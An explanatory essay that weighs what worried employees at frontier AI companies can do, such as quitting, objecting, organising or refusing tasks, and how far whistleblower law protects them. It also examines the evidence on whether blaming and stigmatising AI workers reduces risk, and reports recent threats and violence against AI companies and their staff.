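In early October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of its reporters later named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation and said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

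Casar replied that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. Alexander says instead that the leak concerned OpenAI's experiments with looped transformers, that the accusations now seem to be false, and that the company probably punished people close to the leak to make a point. He doesn't present his evidence. If he is right, the three were not whistleblowers and OpenAI dismissed them for something they hadn't done, whereas Casar's account implies that they did pass on information and had a good reason. The public evidence doesn't show which account is true, because OpenAI has not said what the information was or who received it.

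Either way, other employees have learned that they might be fired on suspicion alone. Alexander's contacts warn that companies check how often each person opened a document that later leaked, since someone agonising over it tends to reread it. Someone who complains internally and then leaks the same complaint is also easy to identify. The contacts recommend talking first to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice.

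### Which disclosures does the law protect?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so the definition covers extinction. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

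The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't qualify. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a qualified colleague with the power to investigate. Reports to newspapers and safety nonprofits aren't protected. Even if the three OpenAI researchers shared what the company says they shared, and did so to protect the public, this law would probably not have protected their jobs.

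Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who tells the government or her superiors about something she reasonably believes breaks the law, but much of what frightens AI researchers is legal. Since Anthropic went public in November, federal law has also protected its staff if they report fraud against shareholders. That could help a researcher who believes the company has misled investors about the safety of its models. In Britain, where many of Google DeepMind's staff work, the law covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, but the conditions for protection are strict if the employee goes to the press.

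In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI employees more widely, including those who report dangers that are not illegal. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Choosing between the options

What a worried employee should do depends largely on her job. A capabilities researcher has the strongest case for resigning publicly, because Alexander's main fear, that the companies will lose the people who make them careful, hardly applies to her unless she can name something dangerous she has prevented. The case for staying is strongest for a safety researcher whose findings can stop a release, but only until managers begin to overrule those findings.

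Quitting also rules out going on strike, whereas an employee who organises first can still resign, and her resignation may attract more attention if twenty colleagues go with her. So it usually makes sense to object first, organise if that fails, and keep a public resignation in reserve. But she can't delay indefinitely. Alexander warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as next year, and a company won't care if someone it no longer needs threatens to leave.

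Some employees compromise by staying but refusing particular tasks. One safety researcher at OpenAI wrote on a forum that they had decided never to help improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, and had kept to this despite many opportunities to help. Refusing keeps the researcher from directly taking part in work they consider harmful, but it slows the company only if nobody else takes the task.

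| Option | What it needs to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quit silently | The employee is hard to replace, and moves to work that doesn't speed up AI | The company replaces her, and nobody learns why she left |
| Quit publicly | She has something credible to say, enough savings to manage without the job, and legal advice about what she may reveal | The news moves on within a week, or the company loses one of its few careful people |
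| Stay and object | Managers need her and believe she might leave | They grow used to her objections, as Johnson did with Moyers, and she keeps finding reasons to stay |
| Refuse certain tasks | The work needs her skills, and her colleagues refuse too | Someone else does the task, or the company fires her for refusing part of her job |
| Organise | Enough scarce researchers join, preferably at several companies, and agree on a specific demand | The members disagree, the law doesn't protect their leaders, or companies outside the agreement overtake theirs |

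## Does blaming AI workers reduce the risk?

People outside the frontier AI companies can't resign from them or go on strike, but they can tell employees that their work is wrong. Even if the employees deserve this blame, it may not make anyone safer. It could even increase the danger, just as a passenger who rightly calls a hijacker a monster may provoke him into killing people.

Undeserved blame can also be useful. In 1757 the British navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost to relieve Minorca, although the court that convicted him had cleared him of cowardice and asked for mercy. Voltaire satirized the execution in *Candide* as a way to encourage the other admirals.

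### What blame is for

The philosopher Angela Smith argues that to blame someone is to protest against how she has treated people, so that nobody thinks the treatment is acceptable. Michael McKenna compares blame to a move in a conversation, because the person blaming asks the wrongdoer to explain herself, apologise or change. Other philosophers stress that blame enforces norms. People who break a norm face scorn and lose friends, and those who see this happen are more likely to keep the norm themselves.

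Success means something different in each of these accounts. A protest outside OpenAI can be worthwhile even if no engineer listens. A demand for an answer has already partly succeeded, since Samuel Marks and Joe Carlsmith have publicly explained why they work at Anthropic. But enforcement reduces the risk only if people stop doing dangerous work, never start it, or do it more carefully.

David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas argued in 2021 that the main function of blame is to signal that the blamer takes a norm seriously. A critic of AI may therefore want to blame its builders partly to convince others that she means what she says about the danger.

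### Who is entitled to blame them?

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways to silence a critic without denying the charge. The accused can reply "you do it too" or "you helped me do it". An engineer at Anthropic could give the first reply to an OpenAI researcher who calls her reckless, and the second to someone who bought newly issued Anthropic shares and then called her a murderer.

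Neither reply shows that the engineer's work is acceptable. If the work endangers everyone, it does so whether or not her critic owns shares. But the critic does lose her standing, meaning her entitlement to demand an answer. Patrick Todd argues that people lose standing when they aren't really committed to the value they appeal to. On that view, the investor could regain her standing by selling her shares and supporting a law that would lower their price.

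Ordinary users are in a better position to object than investors. A nurse whose hospital makes her use ChatGPT has helped OpenAI a little, but she faces the same risk of death as everyone else and had no say in it. It would be odd if a $20 subscription took away her right to object. A campaigner who pays for several chatbots because they save her time is easier to accuse of hypocrisy, but that shouldn't distract from how much more an engineer contributes.

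### The case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, asked readers to call AI's builders evil in a forum comment replying to a post by Nate Soares. He argues that people naturally morally judge persons, not abstract things such as competitive pressure. He says a parent who believed that someone was threatening her children would denounce that person and rally her neighbours. Miller expects the public to doubt the danger if critics stay on friendly terms with the engineers.

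Miller also thinks stigma could work faster than the alternatives. Elections are years apart, AI companies can outspend their opponents on lobbying, and treaties take a long time to negotiate. Critics can make an engineer's job less prestigious, even though they can't take away her salary or shares. He prefers stigma to a boycott because he doubts that hundreds of millions of people will give up Gmail or Windows. He would spare people who work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but not safety researchers at frontier companies, whose work he often regards as public relations.

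His point about sincerity has some experimental support. In a 2016 study, Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people trusted a stranger more if she had given up some of her own money to punish someone else's selfishness. But trusting someone with money is different from believing her forecast about superintelligence. The stranger also gave up money to punish, whereas calling an engineer evil on a forum requires almost no sacrifice. Someone who gives up a friendship or a well-paid job over AI shows sincerity more convincingly.

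In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares instead asks people who want AI to be safer, especially those who work on policy in Washington, to say plainly that AI could kill everyone. He criticises them as timid for talking about milder dangers that they think politicians will find easier to accept. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required annual safety reports. He thinks its moderation made politicians suspicious, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded that it might have passed if it had been slightly weaker. The governor vetoed it in 2024, which is consistent with both views.

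Soares says that courage is about what people say, and that they can say it politely. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he considers it brave for an AI developer to say that nobody should be allowed to race to superintelligence, but that she is trying to build it because she expects to do it better than the next person. He still finds her conduct "perhaps a bit cowardly". Carlsmith comes close to making such a statement in his essay on joining Anthropic.

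His evidence is also about frankness, and it doesn't show that blame works. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. That is a good result for a book with an alarming title, but the sample is tiny, and the book doesn't ask those readers to shun anyone.

### The case against stigma

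Stigma works best on people who care what the critics think. Being called evil may drive out an engineer who worries about the danger, but one who considers the danger absurd can dismiss the charge. The company could then lose its more careful people first, which is also the main objection to mass resignations. Stigma has one advantage over a single resignation, since it can also deter potential replacements, but those it deters are likely to be the worried ones too.

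A forum participant discussing Miller's strategy compared AI to the pornography industry. That industry is stigmatised, yet its leading companies are large, technically capable and run by people the stigma doesn't bother. If AI went the same way, its most powerful systems might come from people who had long ago stopped listening to outsiders.

Stigmatised companies can also pay more. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski reported in 2018 that chief executives in the tobacco, alcohol and gambling industries earn more than similar executives elsewhere, and they interpreted the difference as compensation for stigma. Frontier AI companies can afford to do the same.

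The discussion of Miller's comment also shows how a target may react. Several participants had argued over whether Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps, was evil or merely did evil things. A member of OpenAI's alignment staff, who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. He said he worked on alignment because he took the danger seriously. He was happy to talk to people who disagreed with him, he said, but such comparisons made him less willing to.

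One of his critics answered that he should be able to see why someone who believed in the danger would think he was doing enormous harm. This is true, and being offended by an accusation doesn't show that it's false. But if the critics wanted to change what he did at work, they had made that harder.

Another participant suggested condemning what people do without condemning the people themselves. In this participant's view, critics can tell a young researcher that her work is evil, but calling her evil leaves her no way to change her mind gradually. Miller replied that critics had tried friendly persuasion for a decade, while AI became more powerful faster than it became safer. His complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that stigma would work better. Coxon didn't call his colleagues evil, and two of them publicly agreed with part of what he said.

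People who expect moral reproach from someone often respond by thinking less of that person. Julia Minson and Benoît Monin showed this with meat eaters in 2012. Asked for words they associated with vegetarians, 47% of meat eaters offered something negative, and those who expected vegetarians to look down on them were harsher. In a second experiment, meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined vegetarians judging their morals. AI engineers have more invested in their work than most people have in eating meat, so their reaction could easily be stronger.

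### Experiments on extreme protest

In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on how the public reacts to aggressive activism. Three were preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed to a plan of analysis in advance. Participants learned about protests for causes such as animal rights, banning abortion and opposing Donald Trump. Some protests were moderate, and in others activists did things like block a highway or vandalise property.

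In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were extreme, mainly because they identified less with the activists. In five of the six, they also supported the cause less. This happened largely regardless of their earlier politics. Feinberg and his colleagues called the problem an "activist's dilemma", because the actions that attract attention also drive away supporters.

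But an unpopular group may help its more moderate allies. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement contained a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

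Markus Ostarek and colleagues found similar evidence outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group.

Miller's campaign might therefore be unpopular and still make Soares, or a group that wants a treaty, sound moderate. But calling an engineer evil isn't the same as blocking a road, and nobody seems to have tested whether it has either effect. These studies also measured bystanders' opinions, not the behaviour of the people the activists criticised. They are useful for a campaign that needs voters to support a new law, but they can't show whether an engineer will leave her job when her neighbours shun her.

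### Fossil-fuel divestment

Campaigners against fossil fuels have tried to stigmatise an industry on a much larger scale, by persuading universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in it. In 2013 Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University reviewed this campaign and earlier ones against tobacco, apartheid South Africa and others. They concluded that selling shares would do little direct damage, because other investors would buy them. They expected stigma to matter more, since it can scare off customers, suppliers and potential employees and encourage politicians to pass restrictive laws. Such laws followed nearly all the campaigns they reviewed. But the review can't show that the campaigns caused the laws, because the same public anger could have produced both.

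Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They found that as divestment campaigners brought a more radical position into the debate, previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, received more attention. This is good evidence that stigma can change what people discuss, but it doesn't show whether stigma changed how much oil people burned.

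The effect on recruitment is the most relevant to AI, but it is hard to measure. By one widely reported count, the number of American undergraduates studying petroleum engineering fell by about three-quarters after 2014. Campaigners may have helped make the career unattractive, but the price of oil also collapsed that year and companies laid off many engineers.

Blaming AI workers differs from divesting from oil companies. Divestment targeted firms, so an oil engineer could agree with the campaign without admitting that she was a bad person. The oil industry also had an obvious substitute in renewable energy, which needed some of the same skills. And petroleum engineering lost students during a slump, whereas AI companies have been offering some of the highest salaries in the world.

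### Moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist, studied how decent people do harmful things without feeling guilty. He called the process moral disengagement and listed eight mechanisms. People may find a noble purpose for what they do, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They may say that a superior is responsible, or that so many people are involved that nobody is. They may also play down the consequences, think of the victims as less than human, or blame them.

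Several of these mechanisms resemble arguments that AI researchers use. "We are curing disease" appeals to a noble purpose, "our rivals are more reckless" draws a comparison with something worse, and "I only make the training code faster" plays down the speaker's role. The other mechanisms fit less well. Few people building AI think of humanity, which includes them, as less than human.

We can't tell from Bandura's list whether such an argument is true. A safety researcher who says that her company is more careful than its competitors may be easing her conscience, or she may be right. If critics treat every defence as a rationalization, they will reject any answer she gives, so they have little reason to demand one.

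In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a study of 246 staff at three American prisons. Those who carried out executions showed the most moral disengagement, and those who supported the families and the condemned showed the least. So people in the same institution can think very differently about its work, depending on their role.

No published study seems to measure moral disengagement among the staff of frontier AI companies. The nearest research concerns developers more generally. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 paper and found that they often placed ethical problems elsewhere in the supply chain, before or after their own work. This pattern resembles what Bandura described, but a division of labour can produce it even in people with nothing to feel guilty about.

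Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, suggests other reasons why people keep building AI. They may be too optimistic, or reluctant to abandon work they have spent years on. They can also picture losing a job or falling behind a rival more easily than a machine that kills everyone. These explanations come from general psychology, not from tests on AI researchers. If they are right, critics might do more good by making the danger easier to picture than by shaming researchers.

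The criminologist John Braithwaite distinguished two ways of shaming people in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). One condemns an act while treating the person as someone who still belongs. The other treats her as an outcast, which Braithwaite thought would push her towards people who approve of what she did. Kristina Murphy and Nathan Harris tested this idea on 652 Australian tax offenders. Those who felt the tax office had shamed them in the first way were less likely to report evading tax again. The study relied on self-reports, and unlike AI engineers, the offenders had broken a law that nearly everyone accepts.

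Miller would let builders redeem themselves after months of shame and ostracism, by exposing what their companies do and joining the campaign against superintelligence. Braithwaite's theory implies that this order is wrong. Someone who has just lost her friends outside the industry will find plenty of colleagues ready to tell her she did nothing wrong, and she may never try to redeem herself.

### Threats and violence

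In November 2025, according to WIRED, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence.

A more serious attack took place on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, setting a gate on fire, and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. California prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and he also faces federal charges. He has pleaded not guilty to both sets of charges, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

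The authorities say that he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and that his writings warned of "impending extinction". AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer attributes what happened to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that she told a July hearing he had been suffering from acute psychosis. There are no reports of a trial, so no court has decided between these accounts, and both could be partly true. No public evidence shows that a particular speech, book or campaign led to the attack.

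Police in San Francisco have also responded to several threats against staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records that The Wall Street Journal saw. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and the police made no arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened the children of its employees over something he accused the company of stealing. His complaint doesn't appear to have been about extinction, so not every threat against an AI company should be attributed to that fear.

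Exame also describes a study of the attack on Altman's home by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The study also covered an attack in Indianapolis four days earlier, in which someone fired 13 shots at the front door of a city councillor who had supported a data centre. The researchers thought that opposition to AI could become a motive for terrorism, but they did not find a link between the two attacks or any organisation coordinating them.

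Campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum around two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), which carries an AP report, states that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

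Miller has also rejected violence. He argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023) that it is almost always counterproductive because it makes activists lose their moral advantage, and he later wrote that stigma is not a form of violence. He is right that harsh criticism differs from assault, and critics of a dangerous industry shouldn't have to keep quiet because a stranger might attack someone. But a campaign that publishes engineers' names and calls them traitors to their species can frighten them even if every member is peaceful. Ellis and colleagues report that executives are already reconsidering how they talk about their products in public. If researchers become more guarded too, outsiders will hear less from the people who know most about the danger.
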